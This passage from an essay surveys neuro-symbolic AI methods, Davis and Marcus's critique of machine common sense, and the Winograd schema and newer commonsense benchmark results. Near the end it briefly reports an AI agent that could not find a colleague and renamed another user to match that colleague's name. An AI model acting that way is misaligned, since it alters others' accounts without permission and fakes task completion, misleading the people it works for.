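A designer can instead use a rule to shape the network and then leave the rule behind. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge*, do this by adding a term to the loss, the measure of error that training tries to reduce. Suppose a network labels photographs, and gives one of them 0.9 for "penguin" and 0.6 for "flies". The rule is that penguins don't fly. Treating the labels as independent gives four combinations:

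```
penguin, flies:           0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54   (breaks the rule)
penguin, doesn't fly:     0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36
not a penguin, flies:     0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06
neither:                  0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04
```

The last three satisfy the rule, with a total probability of 0.46. The semantic loss is the negative logarithm of that total, here about 0.78. If training lowered "flies" to 0.1, the total would be 0.91 and the loss only 0.09. For a rule α and output probabilities *p*, the general definition, up to a constant factor, is

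L(α, *p*) = −log Σ ∏ *pᵢ* ∏ (1 − *pᵢ*)

The sum runs over every combination of labels that satisfies α. In each combination, the first product covers the labels that apply and the second those that don't. The training program multiplies this loss by a weight the designer chooses and adds it to the ordinary loss. Because the added loss doesn't use the correct label, the network can also learn from unlabelled photographs.

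Logic tensor networks use the degrees of truth of fuzzy logic instead of probabilities. In an example from *logLTN* (2023), each person is a list of numbers, a network takes two people and outputs the degree to which the first is a friend of the second, and a rule requires friendship to be mutual. If A holds to degree *a* and B to degree *b*, then "A and B" holds to degree *ab* rather than the smaller of the two, "not A" to degree 1 − *a*, and "A or B" to degree *a* + *b* − *ab*. "For all" is a kind of average. *Neuro-Symbolic Learning for Predictive Process Monitoring via Two-Stage Logic Tensor Networks* (2026) gives a version with an adjustable strictness *p*. If a rule holds to degrees 1, 1 and 0.4 in three cases, its overall degree is 0.8 when *p* is 1 and about 0.65 when *p* is 2. The loss in *Logic Tensor Networks* (2020) is one minus the degree to which all the rules together hold.

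Degrees of truth take little computation, but the result can depend on how someone wrote the rule. "A" and "A and A" mean the same thing, yet if A is true to degree 0.5, the product version of "and" gives the second a degree of 0.25. The semantic loss is the same for any two logically equivalent rules, but computing it requires a sum over all the combinations that satisfy the rule, and there can be an enormous number of them.

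Once training ends, either method leaves an ordinary network that contains weights but no rule, and nothing checks its output against the rule any more. The penalty doesn't guarantee that the network will follow the rule, partly because it was only one term in a total, so training can leave some violations in place if that reduces error elsewhere. It also covered only the training examples, so a new photograph may again get 0.9 for "penguin" and 0.6 for "flies", and the system will print both labels. Xu and colleagues tested a network that had to mark the shortest route through a four-by-four grid. Adding the penalty raised the share of answers that were connected paths between the right points from 7% to 70%, but the other 30% still weren't valid routes.

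### A network that guides a search

Scaraggi and colleagues cite AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, as a case of a neural network serving as a heuristic inside a symbolic problem solver. The program's central component is a symbolic search, which starts from the current position and uses the rules of Go to generate legal moves, replies to them, and replies to those. The resulting tree of moves soon becomes too large to explore in full, so neural networks guide the search. A policy network gives each legal move a probability, based on how likely a strong player would be to choose it. A value network estimates the chance of winning from a given position.

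At each step down the tree, the program scores every available move and follows the one with the highest score. The score is the average result of the search below that move so far, plus a bonus proportional to the policy network's probability for the move divided by one plus the number of earlier visits. For a move with a probability of 0.6 and five visits, this ratio is 0.6 ÷ 6 = 0.1, while for an untried move with a probability of 0.3 it is 0.3. If their average results are about equal, the program tries the second move next. When it reaches a new position, it estimates the chance of winning, partly with the value network and partly by quickly playing the game out, and passes the result back up the tree. After many thousands of rounds, it plays the move it has visited most.

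A person can read the rules, the part of the tree that the program explored, the number of visits and the estimates, and can find out which reply the program predicted. But they can't tell what in a position led to the value network's estimate, or why the policy network gave a move a very low probability. The rules guarantee only that every move is legal. The search can correct the networks by looking further ahead, although it may barely examine a strong move that the policy network rated very low.

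### A language model that writes a program or a query

Program-Aided Language models, a method from 2022, leave the calculation to an ordinary programming language. Suppose someone asks how many books remain in a library that received 23 boxes of 48 books and lent out 317. Instead of predicting the answer token by token, the language model writes a short program:

```
received = 23 * 48
lent = 317
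print(received - lent)
```

A Python interpreter runs the program and returns 787. The user can read every line, and anyone who runs the program again gets the same result, but the user can't see how the model turned the question into those lines. If the model had written a plus sign in the last line, the interpreter would have correctly run that program and returned 1,421 without an error, because it has no access to the question.

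The same division of work applies to stored facts. A knowledge graph is a database of triples, each with two items and a relation between them, such as (Marie Curie, born in, Warsaw) and (Warsaw, capital of, Poland). To answer "Of which country is Marie Curie's birthplace the capital?", the model writes a query with blanks:

```
(Marie Curie, born in, ?city)
(?city, capital of, ?country)
```

The database program looks for values that fit both lines and returns Poland. The user can check the query and the two triples, and an editor can correct a wrong triple without retraining anything. But if either triple is missing, the query returns nothing, even though the model's weights may well hold the answer. In many systems the language model then writes the final reply from the retrieved facts, and it may misreport them even when the query and triples are correct.

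Language models can also write the rules that constrain another network. In *Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors*, Bortolotti, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave open-weight models descriptions of rules in English and asked for logical formulas, which other programs then compiled. They scored each formula by comparing the combinations it allowed with the correct ones, with 1 for a perfect match. On their own benchmark, the models averaged 0.58 when they wrote Python for a constraint library called CPMpy, and 0.36 when they wrote the solver's raw notation directly. The best model averaged 0.79 across all formats. The formulas were often wrong, but an expert can read them before anyone relies on them.

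### A layer that checks or blocks outputs

A symbolic part that operates after the network can rule out violations. *Semantic Probabilistic Layers for Neuro-Symbolic Learning* (Ahmed, Teso and colleagues, 2022) builds one as the last layer of a network. Applied to the penguin photograph, the layer sets the probability of the forbidden combination to zero and divides the other three by their total, 0.46. "Penguin, doesn't fly" rises from 0.36 to 0.78 and becomes the answer. The semantic loss uses the same 0.46 to discourage violations in training, whereas the layer uses it each time the system runs.

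Ahmed and colleagues compared the two on maps from the computer game *Warcraft II*, where the network had to mark the minimum-weight route across a grid of 12 by 12 squares. A plain network labelled 97.7% of the squares correctly, but only 56.9% of its routes were valid, because one wrong square can break a route. The semantic loss raised the share of valid routes to 61.2%, and the layer raised it to 100%.

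An answer that satisfies the rules can still be wrong. *CASPER* (Konathala, Andolfi and Giunchiglia, 2026) presents a layer that sets the outputs one at a time, in an order the designer chooses. For each output, the layer picks the most probable value that the rules and its earlier choices still allow. A compilation step beforehand ensures that no choice leads to a dead end. If "penguin" comes first, the layer sets it to true and must then set "flies" to false. If "flies" comes first, the layer sets it to true, because its probability of 0.6 is more than half, and must then set "penguin" to false, although the network gave "penguin" 0.9. Both answers obey the rule. On Sudoku puzzles, 66% of the boards the layer produced were correct.

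Shielding applies a run-time check to a system that acts, such as a robot or a software agent. The designer writes a specification and a model of how actions change the surroundings. Each time the network proposes an action, the shield checks whether it could lead to a violation of the specification, and then allows, changes or blocks it. Suppose a warehouse robot must never hit a person and needs two metres to stop. A shield that intervened only when the robot was one metre away would act too late, so it has to look several steps ahead. Looking further ahead takes much more computation. Marra and colleagues point out that a shield can also operate during training, when a robot that learns by trial and error might otherwise hurt someone.

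A person can read the specification, the proposed action and the reason the shield blocked it, but not why the network proposed it. As with any verified system, the guarantee depends on correct inputs, so the shield can't protect a person the robot's camera misses. Marra and colleagues suggest probabilistic guarantees for such cases. They consider it an open question when guarantees about single components extend to a complete system of models, tools and other software.

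The specification can be wrong as well. Bortolotti and colleagues illustrate their method with the rule that if the light is green and the road is clear, the car moves forward. Of the eight combinations of light, road and movement, the rule forbids only the one in which the car stays put at a green light on a clear road, so it allows a car to drive through a red light. Forbidding too much does more damage in a hard layer. In one of their tests, a formula written by a small language model allowed only 2% of the combinations it should have, and a layer that enforces such a formula can never output the rest. Used as a penalty, the same formula would only have biased the training.

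### What exact reasoning costs

The 0.40 for the digit sum and the 0.46 for the penguin rule both come from weighted model counting, which adds up the probabilities of all combinations that satisfy a formula. Doing this exactly is #P-hard, which means it is at least as hard as counting the solutions of any problem whose solutions are easy to check one by one, and no known method is fast in every case. A pair of *N*-digit numbers has 10²ᴺ possible readings. *DPNL* (Valentin, Genevès and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which DeepProbLog could learn to add two-digit numbers but ran out of time with three digits. Although addition itself is trivial for a computer, considering every pair of numbers that could have produced the answer takes a long time.

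Compilation saves work when a formula has a convenient structure. In an example from Manhaeve and colleagues, a burglary (probability 0.1) or an earthquake (0.2) sets off an alarm, and Mary calls if she hears it (0.5). There are eight combinations of these events, and three of them lead to a call, with probabilities of 0.09, 0.04 and 0.01. A compiler can rearrange the sum:

0.5 × (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.14

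This arrangement of additions and multiplications is called an arithmetic circuit. The system builds it once and reuses it whenever the network produces new probabilities, and each use takes time proportional to the circuit's size. But in the worst case, that size grows exponentially with the size of the formula. For the 12-by-12 Warcraft maps, the circuit in Ahmed and colleagues' experiment had a size of about ten billion.

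CASPER avoids the count because it needs one permitted answer rather than the total probability of all of them. Konathala and colleagues report that on 30-by-30 maps the exact methods timed out and the approximate ones produced valid routes less than 7% of the time, while every route from CASPER was valid. CASPER's speed excludes the time taken to compile its rules beforehand. Compilation derives new rules from combinations of old ones, and the number of possible combinations doubles with each additional rule that mentions the same variable.

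Other researchers approximate the count. A system called Scallop can keep only the *k* most probable explanations. With *k* = 1, it would keep "1 and 2" in the digit example and estimate the probability of 3 as 0.28 instead of 0.40. The choice of *k* limits the computation but not the error, which depends on the probability of the discarded explanations.

Valentin and colleagues' method limits the error. It divides the possibilities into regions and uses a program to check whether all, none or an unknown part of each region gives the answer in question. If the first digit is 0, no available second digit makes 3, so the method drops that region and lowers the upper bound from 1 to 0.9. If the first digit is 1, a second digit of 2 adds 0.28 to the lower bound, and a second digit of 1 subtracts 0.42 from the upper bound. The true probability must then lie between 0.28 and 0.48. The search can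 stop there and report the midpoint, 0.38, which is off by at most 0.10, or examine the last region and get exactly 0.40.

With four-digit numbers, stopping early cut the reasoning time per training example from 6.1 seconds to 0.27 and lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. But training failed when the reasoning stopped too early. On a small Sudoku task with yes-or-no answers, accuracy was close to chance with 0.06 seconds per example and 88% with 0.08.

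A third approach, A-NeSI, trains another network to predict the result of the count. It was the fastest on eight-digit numbers, taking about 0.01 seconds per example compared with 1.9 for Valentin and colleagues' method. But it provides no bounds, and it replaces a readable calculation with a second opaque network.

A developer can train a system with rough estimates and still keep the guarantee at run time by checking every final answer. Checking whether one proposed route is connected takes almost no time, even on a map with too many routes to add up all their probabilities. The developer also has to decide what the system does when an answer fails the check.

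### Why the symbolic part need not be differentiable

LeCun's technical objection to hybrids assumed that the symbolic part must be differentiable, meaning that it responds smoothly to small adjustments. Marra and colleagues list this belief among the field's misconceptions. Training requires calculating how the result changes when the network's outputs change, and the digit example shows that this is possible with a discrete program. The addition rule only determines which pairs of digits make 3. The probability that the digits add up to 3 is then a sum of products of digit probabilities, so it changes smoothly with them. For example, raising the second image's probability of being 2 by 0.01 raises the probability of a total of 3 by 0.007.

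*EM-NeSy* (Seibt, De Raedt and Marra, 2026) separates the two parts completely. Any reasoning program can be used to calculate how probable each symbol is, given the correct answer (the right-hand column of the table in the digit example). The training program then uses those probabilities as targets and adjusts the network in the ordinary way, without passing any gradient through the reasoning program. This gives the same gradient as the standard method when the reasoning is exact, but approximate reasoning changes the targets and may change any guarantees about learning.

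Marra and colleagues describe other ways to join the two parts. In abductive learning, a logic program revises the network's symbols until they agree with the rules and the known answer, and the revised symbols become training labels. If the network reads 1 and 1 but the sum is 3, the program changes one of the digits to a 2. Another method runs a solver several times on slightly altered inputs and uses the differences between its solutions to estimate which way to adjust the network. This method treats the solver as a black box but requires extra runs.

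### Readable checkpoints as a design goal

Yang (2026), in *Generative Interpretability via Scalable Neuro-Symbolic Models*, proposes making readability a design requirement. Most research on understanding language models uses separate tools to examine a network after training, and Yang objects that these tools introduce their own errors and seldom help anyone correct a model in use. Yang uses "generative interpretability" to mean that a model, while computing an answer, exposes intermediate checkpoints that people can understand without extra tools and can edit to change the rest of the computation.

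In Yang's example, a system that handles refund requests has a checkpoint at the refund amount. If the system arrived at $900 for a $90 order, an employee or an automatic audit could correct the figure before the refund was paid. The digit probabilities in DeepProbLog are close to such a checkpoint, because changing them changes the sum. A rule used only as a training penalty does not provide a checkpoint.

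Yang wants several checkpoints because a single one may not show which step caused an error, but does not ask for the whole network to be readable. Networks store far more concepts than they have dimensions by using overlapping directions, and Yang argues that giving every direction one clear meaning would sharply reduce what a model can represent.

The paper argues for a design and does not report a general-purpose model built this way. It also claims too much when it calls such checkpoints the minimum that auditing requires. A shield that blocks any refund larger than the original payment would stop the $900 refund without access to the model's internals. Checkpoints would also make it possible to find and repair the faulty step, provided the symbol labelled "refund amount" really holds the refund amount.

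Yang acknowledges that existing systems of this kind mostly use small networks on narrow tasks. One obstacle is deciding which knowledge belongs in which part. A network is suited to judging whether two words are near-synonyms, since that is a matter of degree. Checking whether a line of code is grammatical suits the symbolic part because the rules are exact. Another obstacle is the number of symbols needed. A refund system can manage with a few dozen, but a model that answers questions about anything would need symbols for everything, which the builders of Cyc have been trying to write down since the 1980s. Yang suggests merging the many symbolic systems that already exist and using data to align and extend them.

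## Davis and Marcus on common sense, and how later models score

In *Commonsense Reasoning and Commonsense Knowledge in Artificial Intelligence*, Davis and Marcus (2015) argued that AI had made very slow progress on common sense, the everyday knowledge of objects, time, space and people that adults take for granted. For example, if someone sticks a pin into a carrot and pulls it out, the hole is in the carrot. Few texts mention this, because readers already know it. Minsky had listed the kinds of knowledge a listener brings to "Mary gave Jack the book", and twenty-five years later Davis and Marcus asked how much of it any program could supply. Their evidence consists mostly of single examples, each chosen to show what word statistics might miss.

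### The electrician, the horse's head and the robot waiter

German has one verb for a person who is working (*arbeiten*) and another for a machine that is working (*funktionieren*). On 9 June 2015 Davis and Marcus tried four sentences on Google Translate:

| English sentence | Verb in the translation | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| The electrician is working. | arbeitet | labours |
| The telephone is working. | funktioniert | functions |
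| The electrician that came to fix the telephone is working. | funktioniert | functions |
| The telephone on the desk is working. | arbeitet | labours |

The program translated the short sentences correctly but got the long ones wrong. Davis and Marcus attributed this to how it used nearby words. In its texts, the German word for "electrician" often appeared near the German word for "labouring", but the program lost this association when a few extra words separated them. A system that used the fact that telephones are machines would choose the same verb however long the sentence was.

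A translation test of four sentences on one day can expose a weak method, but it can't show how often the method fails. Davis and Marcus warned in a footnote that the same query could give a different translation minutes later. The test also couldn't show what a better statistical system might do.

Their other examples describe inferences that a competent system would have to make. In *The Godfather*, the film producer Jack Woltz finds the severed head of a horse in his bed, and the audience understands at once that Tom Hagen is threatening him. Written out, roughly, the audience has grasped this:

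```
Hagen planned on
   Woltz working out that
      Hagen was behind the horse's head, and that its purpose was
         to make Woltz see that
            Hagen can get him killed
               unless he cooperates
```

A robot waiter needs less subtlety, but it has to act. If a guest asks for wine and the glass has a dead cockroach in it, the robot should not pour. A cleaning robot that meets a cat should not run it over or put it away on a shelf.

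### Where symbolic methods had worked

By 2015 researchers had good theories of four kinds of commonsense reasoning, all of them symbolic. One was reasoning about categories, as in the network of birds and penguins. Another was reasoning about time, which Davis and Marcus considered largely solved. If Mozart was born before Beethoven and died at a younger age, a program can establish who died first by adding two inequalities:

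```
birth year of Mozart     <  birth year of Beethoven
age of Mozart at death   <  age of Beethoven at death
-----------------------------------------------------
death year of Mozart     <  death year of Beethoven
```

Theories of action worked for prediction and planning if events happened one at a time, their outcomes were certain, nothing changed without an event, and a single actor knew everything relevant. Researchers had relaxed several of these conditions. Qualitative reasoning dealt with the direction of change. For example, if the gas in a closed container gets hotter, its pressure rises. Engineers had used this kind of reasoning to analyse faults in car electrics.

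Each theory failed to handle some everyday situations. A program could order dates once it had them, but it could not reliably assign dates to the events in a news story. Planners had no good way to connect "getting to know my significant other's parents" with the movements of a knife through a courgette, though slicing off a finger while cooking would affect both. Qualitative reasoning could not explain why an American football rolls smoothly on its side but not end over end, because that depends on its three-dimensional shape.

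### Five obstacles, and the long tail in particular

Common sense was difficult to represent partly because researchers had hardly studied everyday ideas about biology or social institutions. Situations that seem simple can also have complicated logical structures, as the threat to Woltz in *The Godfather* does, and nobody knew even in principle how to express some of them in logic. Logicians could describe what poker players know about each other's cards by pretending that every player thinks everything through, but they had no workable account of how a teacher thinks about what students have failed to understand.

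Another obstacle was that commonsense conclusions are usually plausible rather than certain. Methods such as circumscription deal with defaults, but people also reason from similar cases, unreliable reports and the absence of information, and no theory combined all of these. It was also hard to choose how general a rule should be. The rule that a pin stuck into a carrot leaves a hole might extend to nails in wood, staples in paper or a finger pushed through a knitted mitten, but it fails for a pin in water because the hole closes at once.

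The fifth obstacle, the long tail, bears most directly on learning from text. In many kinds of data, a few items are very common and a vast number are very rare. The phrase "of the year" is very common, but in June 2015 Google found no instance of "moldy blueberry soda" or "gymnasts writing novels", though any English speaker understands them. Such rare phrases are normal in real writing. One book review contained at least eight three-word phrases, without proper names, that Google found nowhere else.

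Suppose 100 common kinds of situation make up 80% of a robot waiter's work, and 100,000 rare kinds share the other 20% equally. Developers who cover all the common kinds have covered 80% of the work. Covering another 1,000 kinds, ten times as many, adds only 0.2 percentage points. Davis and Marcus often saw this pattern in AI, with rapid progress to a mediocre level and then slower and slower improvement.

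Davis and Marcus conjectured that common sense has a long tail in two senses, with many facts that texts rarely mention and that a robot rarely needs. Their example is that a waiter should not serve wine with a cockroach in it. They measured neither frequency. The argument is strongest against systems that store facts one at a time, whether people write the facts or a program collects them. As they conceded in another footnote, an intelligent robot would presumably infer the cockroach rule from more general knowledge when it needed it, so a rare case need not be hard for such a robot. How much of a problem the long tail is for neural networks therefore depends on how well they generalise.

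Progress was also slow because developers had little commercial incentive. A small amount of common sense isn't very useful, so a developer would have to finish a large part of the work before seeing any return.

### Why they wanted the approaches combined

Davis and Marcus sorted the research into five approaches and judged how much each one emphasised eight objectives.

| Objective | Mathematical logic | Informal theories | Large hand-built knowledge bases | Web mining | Crowdsourcing |
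|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General reasoning architecture | Substantial | Little | Substantial | Moderate | Little |
| Plausible inference | Substantial | Moderate | Substantial | Little | Little |
| Range of reasoning modes | Moderate | Substantial | Moderate | Little | Little |
| Careful analysis of basic domains | Substantial | Little | Moderate | Little | Little |
| Breadth | Little | Moderate | Substantial | Substantial | Substantial |
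| Independence from experts | Little | Little | Little | Substantial | Substantial |
| Concern with applications | Moderate | Substantial | Substantial | Moderate | Moderate |
| Modelling human thought | Little | Substantial | Little | Little | Moderate |

Mathematical logic was the only approach that involved substantial effort to analyse basic domains such as time and space, and the only one with little breadth. Web mining and crowdsourcing did not rely on experts, but neither did much plausible inference. The table has no separate column for purely neural systems.

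Davis and Marcus criticized symbolic work as heavily as statistical work. Logicians had published over a thousand papers on qualitative spatial reasoning in more than twenty years, but very little of this work addressed problems that might arise in practice. Work on informal theories, such as those based on frames, could amount to no more than striking anecdotes and programs that worked on a handful of cases.

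Web mining produced many facts, but their quality was very uneven. NELL, a program that had been extracting facts from web pages since 2010, had 9,047 entries for "amphibian" and none for "poem". It also assigned 99.6% confidence to the statement that "louis_pasteur_and_robert_koch" is a scientist. Volunteers avoided the worst of these errors but still confused different kinds of relationship. ConceptNet, a knowledge base built from public contributions, used the same kind of link to record that cakes and cooks both serve to satisfy hunger. Davis and Marcus illustrated the problem with an imagined well-meaning robot that acts on this link and fricassees the cook.

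Davis and Marcus did not expect any single approach to solve the problem. They wanted all five lines of work to continue and researchers to do more to integrate them. For example, a careful theory of time or space might help a program interpret facts it had mined from the web. They also asked for benchmarks, of which the field had "essentially none". The table shows that the approaches had different strengths, which is a reasonable argument for trying combinations. It does not show that a combination would keep the strengths and lose the weaknesses, and the paper reports no experiment testing this.

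### Cyc

The largest attempt to write common sense down by hand is Cyc, which Doug Lenat began in 1984 as a ten-year project. He planned to encode the knowledge in 400 sample articles from a desk encyclopedia, along with everything a reader must already know to understand them. The work was still going on thirty years later. OpenCyc 4.0, the public version from June 2012, contained 239,000 concepts and about two million facts, mostly about categories. The version for researchers contained 500,000 concepts and five million facts.

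Outsiders could not tell how much common sense Cyc contained. Davis and Marcus did not know how much of it concerned everyday inference and how much concerned special subjects such as medical records or terrorism. The project seemed to have dropped its goal of 400 articles early on, without announcing it. Researchers had reported successful uses in web search, question answering and intelligence analysis, but nobody had published an evaluation of what Cyc contained and could do. Several organisations had evaluated it but kept the results private.

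Outsiders who tried to use Cyc disagreed about how usable it was. Conesa, Storey and Sugumaran complained in 2010 about its microtheories, which are sets of statements that hold in a particular context. The research version had more than 20,000 of them, in a hierarchy up to 50 levels deep. Some were almost empty, and redundant links made the hierarchy hard to follow.

A person can read any single statement in Cyc, yet capable outsiders could not work out what the whole system knew.

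Lenat died in 2023, soon after he and Marcus proposed joining Cyc to language models. By then, research on common sense had largely moved to other methods. In their January 2025 essay *AI still lacks “common” sense, 70 years later*, Marcus and Davis mention Lenat's work among earlier efforts. They name three approaches that became popular in the previous fifteen years, none of which is building knowledge bases by hand.

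### How language models beat the Winograd schemas

One of Davis and Marcus's examples from 2015 soon became a test of their whole argument. In the sentence "The city council refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence", the word "they" means the council. If "advocated" replaces "feared", "they" means the demonstrators. The example comes from Terry Winograd's 1972 doctoral thesis, and Davis and Marcus wrote that "no purely linguistic clue suffices" to settle which group is meant.

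Hector Levesque had proposed a test made of such pairs, called Winograd schemas, as an alternative to the Turing test. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan et al., 2022), whose co-authors include Davis and Marcus, tells its history. Davis also wrote many of the schemas. In the best-known pair, a trophy doesn't fit in a suitcase because it is too large in one sentence and too small in the other. The two sentences in a pair may differ only in a word or two, and simple associations must not give the answer away, which rules out a pair about whether a racing car or a school bus was going fast. The examiner picks one sentence from each pair at random, so a trick such as always choosing the nearest noun succeeds only half the time.

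At the only Winograd Schema competition, in 2016, six systems attempted 60 pronoun problems taken from published texts. The best, a neural system, scored 58%. Most of the others used hand-written knowledge. Their builders had supplied only what the published examples required, so these systems did no better than chance on new problems. In May 2019 Kocijan and others reached 72.5% on a standard set of 273 schema sentences, using a language model with extra training on similar problems. By November another team had reached 90.1%.

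Part of that score came from flaws in the test. Other researchers found that simple associations solve 37 of the 273 sentences. In one, a tree has crashed through a roof and the speaker has to get "it" repaired. "It" is easy to identify because people repair roofs far more often than trees. But a system that got all 37 that way and guessed the rest would average only about 57%, so obvious associations alone can't explain a score of 90%. Another group also blamed lenient scoring and overlap with training data. When they corrected for these problems, the scores of the models they tested dropped significantly.

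Kocijan and colleagues concluded that the test had failed as a proxy for common sense. They admitted they had been wrong to assume that resolving a pronoun requires commonsense knowledge just because people seem to use it. They also thought the schemas covered too few subjects, with hardly anything on crafts or farming and only one schema on what people know about other people's beliefs. They warned that a test may be less conclusive because it is easy to mark. They preferred longer tasks with free answers, such as discussing a whole document, though these are much harder to score.

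It isn't quite fair to say that they lowered the value of the test only after machines had passed it, because the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had warned Davis in 2011 that engineers would find "clever tricks" for this one narrow task. But their conclusion also weakens the 2015 examples. If a system can resolve a pronoun without common sense, a system that fails to resolve one may lack something other than common sense. The same applies to the examples of the electrician and the telephone.

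### What commonsense benchmarks measure

Davis and Marcus had asked for benchmarks, and researchers went on to build many. Davis later surveyed 139 of them, covering text, images and simulated environments. According to *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (2026), he found that they had mistakes in the marked answers, covered too little, and were unclear about what they were supposed to measure.

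In the HellaSwag benchmark, models choose the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene. In *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, Chizhov, Changalidis and colleagues (2025) found that it contains ungrammatical questions, misleading prompts and items with several equally good answers. Models often chose the same answer even when the researchers replaced the scene with irrelevant text.

Repairing the questions in commonsense benchmarks may not be enough to make them good measures of common sense. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Gevers and Daelemans (2026) tested 23 models on four well-known commonsense benchmarks, repaired or reworded versions of the same four, and eight other tasks that need unstated knowledge, such as understanding an indirect request. Once model size and general ability were accounted for, the benchmark scores consistently predicted results on only a few of the eight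 tasks. The strongest links were with a task about false beliefs and one about physically plausible stories. The revised benchmarks predicted no better than the originals. A benchmark about social situations did not predict social tasks especially well, as it should have if it measured a distinct social skill. The models were all open-weight, with at most 72 billion weights. Some of the eight tasks were very small, so the weak links may partly be noise.

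### Humanity's First Exam

Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, put 544 easy questions to 18 models, nearly all released since the summer of 2026. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many in front have no steam rising from them. The models had no search tool and could not run code, so the results describe purely neural systems.

The questions come in 136 families of four: an original and three variants with different names, wording or layout. An original was included only if at least one of five models from earlier in the year got it wrong at least once in four tries, and at least three out of four people solved it. Because the originals were all questions that a model had gotten wrong, the exam's scores don't measure how often models make errors in everyday use.

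On a single try, the five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly. The stricter measure is the chance that a model gives 16 right answers out of 16, four to each question in a family. Each model answered every question six times. If *c* of the six answers were right, the chance that four of them picked at random are all right is

C(*c*, 4) ÷ C(6, 4)

where C(*n*, 4) is the number of ways to choose four things from *n*. Multiplying the results for the four questions gives the score for the family. A model that is right every time on three questions and five times out of six on the fourth has answered 23 of 24 correctly, or 96%. Its score for that family is 1 × 1 × 1 × 5/15, or 33%.

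The top five models averaged 86% on this measure, from 80.5% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon to 92.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. The weakest of the 18 models scored 18.6%. Much of the drop comes simply from multiplying probabilities, but it still matters to anyone who wants to leave a model unattended on a task with many easy steps. There is no comparable human figure, because the people in the study answered each original question once and never saw the variants. Individually, they were right 90.8% of the time.

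A model that lacked the idea behind a family should fail all four of its questions, and this seldom happened. Gemini 4 Carbon had a 93.8% chance of answering a given question correctly four times in a row. If its failures on the four questions were independent, its family score would be 0.938⁴, or 77.4%, and its actual score was only slightly higher. Kelly and colleagues infer that the top models rarely fail because they lack the underlying ability.

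Still, the failures follow a pattern. On average, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong all six times, and different models tended to fail on the same variant. In one family of questions about spatial relations, 15 of the 18 models failed the same question but had little trouble with the other three.

Two language models classified the wrong answers and attributed 72% and 73% of them to misperceived images, mainly misjudged positions and miscounted objects. Longer reasoning helped much less with pictures than with text. It raised Gemini 4 Carbon's strict score by 42 points on mathematical and symbolic questions but by only 3 points on vision questions.

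Models did far worse in July on a harder visual test, *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026), which has 85 problems that involve scanning a picture or tracing a path through it. Three people averaged 96.1%, while GPT-5.5, the best of six models, scored 10.6%. Most of the models in Kelly and colleagues' study are newer than these six.

Only 16 of the 544 questions in Humanity's First Exam are labelled "commonsense and physical reasoning", so the headline scores are at best indirect evidence about the kind of common sense Davis and Marcus described. In only 8% of wrong answers, the model accepted a false premise or solved the familiar version of a puzzle and missed a changed detail. In these errors the model treated a rare case as a common one, as the 2015 argument about the long tail would suggest.

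### What a right answer leaves open

In the earlier example, the trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because "it" is too large. A system might correctly pick the trophy by using a general rule about containers, or by using a cruder pattern in which "too large" refers to the first thing mentioned and "too small" to the second. Both methods also give the right answer when "large" is changed to "small". But in "The suitcase can't hold the trophy because it is too small", the pattern wrongly picks the trophy.

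Variants of a test question can rule out such shortcuts one at a time. A model that answers many variants correctly has a real capability, whatever produces it. But a set of rules, a database of packing advice and a network with billions of weights could all give the same answers to the same questions, yet differ in whether anyone could find and correct the knowledge behind a wrong answer.

The errors suggest that people and models often work differently. Of the questions Kelly and colleagues considered, people did worst on logical deduction, which models almost always got right. Models had the most trouble with tasks such as counting objects and reading text in pictures, which people found easy. Across 19 categories, the correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64. This supports the warning from Kocijan and colleagues about inferring a method from a result, but it doesn't identify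 the method the models use.

An obvious remedy is to ask a model to explain its answers, and researchers suggested adding explanations to the Winograd test as early as 2013. In 2022 Kocijan and colleagues reported that models that answered correctly often could not pick the right explanation. Even a good explanation might not reflect how the model reached its answer.

### What Marcus has argued since

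In their January 2025 essay, Marcus and Davis argued that many of the problems they had raised ten years earlier were still unsolved. They rejected the three newer approaches, including physical simulation and video generation. Physical simulation, as in video games, works well only for predictions, and only with an accurate physical model, detailed measurements and a use for precise results. A household robot seldom has all of these. Video generators produce attractive pictures, but the objects in them don't behave like real ones.

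When one silly mistake in language models is fixed, others turn up. One recent model implied that an astronaut on the far side of the Moon could see the Earth. Davis and Marcus also cited a test in which the best AI agent completed 24% of the office tasks. One agent in the test could not find the colleague it was supposed to ask, so it renamed another user with that colleague's name. Davis and Marcus expected agents to work poorly until researchers made major progress on common sense.

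Those examples come from models of 2024. A silly mistake also doesn't necessarily show that a model lacks a faculty. Astral Codex Ten's *somewhat contra marcus on ai scaling* had objected that humans don't have tidy world models either, only messy habits of thought that approximate one when they work well. The results from Humanity's First Exam give the objection some support, since a model that fails one question usually answers very similar ones correctly. But Davis and Marcus's criticism about space has held up better than their criticism about language, because recent models still make the most mistakes on positions and counts in pictures. It is less clear whether those errors come from poor reasoning about objects, as Davis and Marcus would argue, or just from misperceiving the pictures.

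Marcus still thinks AI is missing something. In December 2025, he argued in Marketplace's *large language models versus world models* that systems with an internal model of how the world works are the key to artificial general intelligence. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, called the proof "truly, genuinely amazing" but denied that general intelligence had arrived, because a brilliant mathematician had guided the work for months. This standard is much more demanding than knowing whether sticking a pin in a carrot makes a hole in the carrot or in the pin.

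## Experiments comparing hybrid with purely neural systems

Researchers can't tell from a right answer what kind of representation produced it. They can learn more by giving a hybrid and a purely neural system the same task, provided that both have the same training data, similar amounts of computation and the same tools. The researchers also have to tune the rival system as carefully as their own.

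Hand-written knowledge is a form of help too. Suppose a network needs 10,000 labelled photographs to learn which birds fly, and a hybrid does as well with 1,000 photographs and the rule that penguins don't fly. The hybrid needs 9,000 fewer photographs only because someone wrote down the rule. That may be very worthwhile, but it isn't evidence that the hybrid is better at learning, because the network never got the rule. A language model that runs code is also already a hybrid, so testing it with code measures something different from testing it without.

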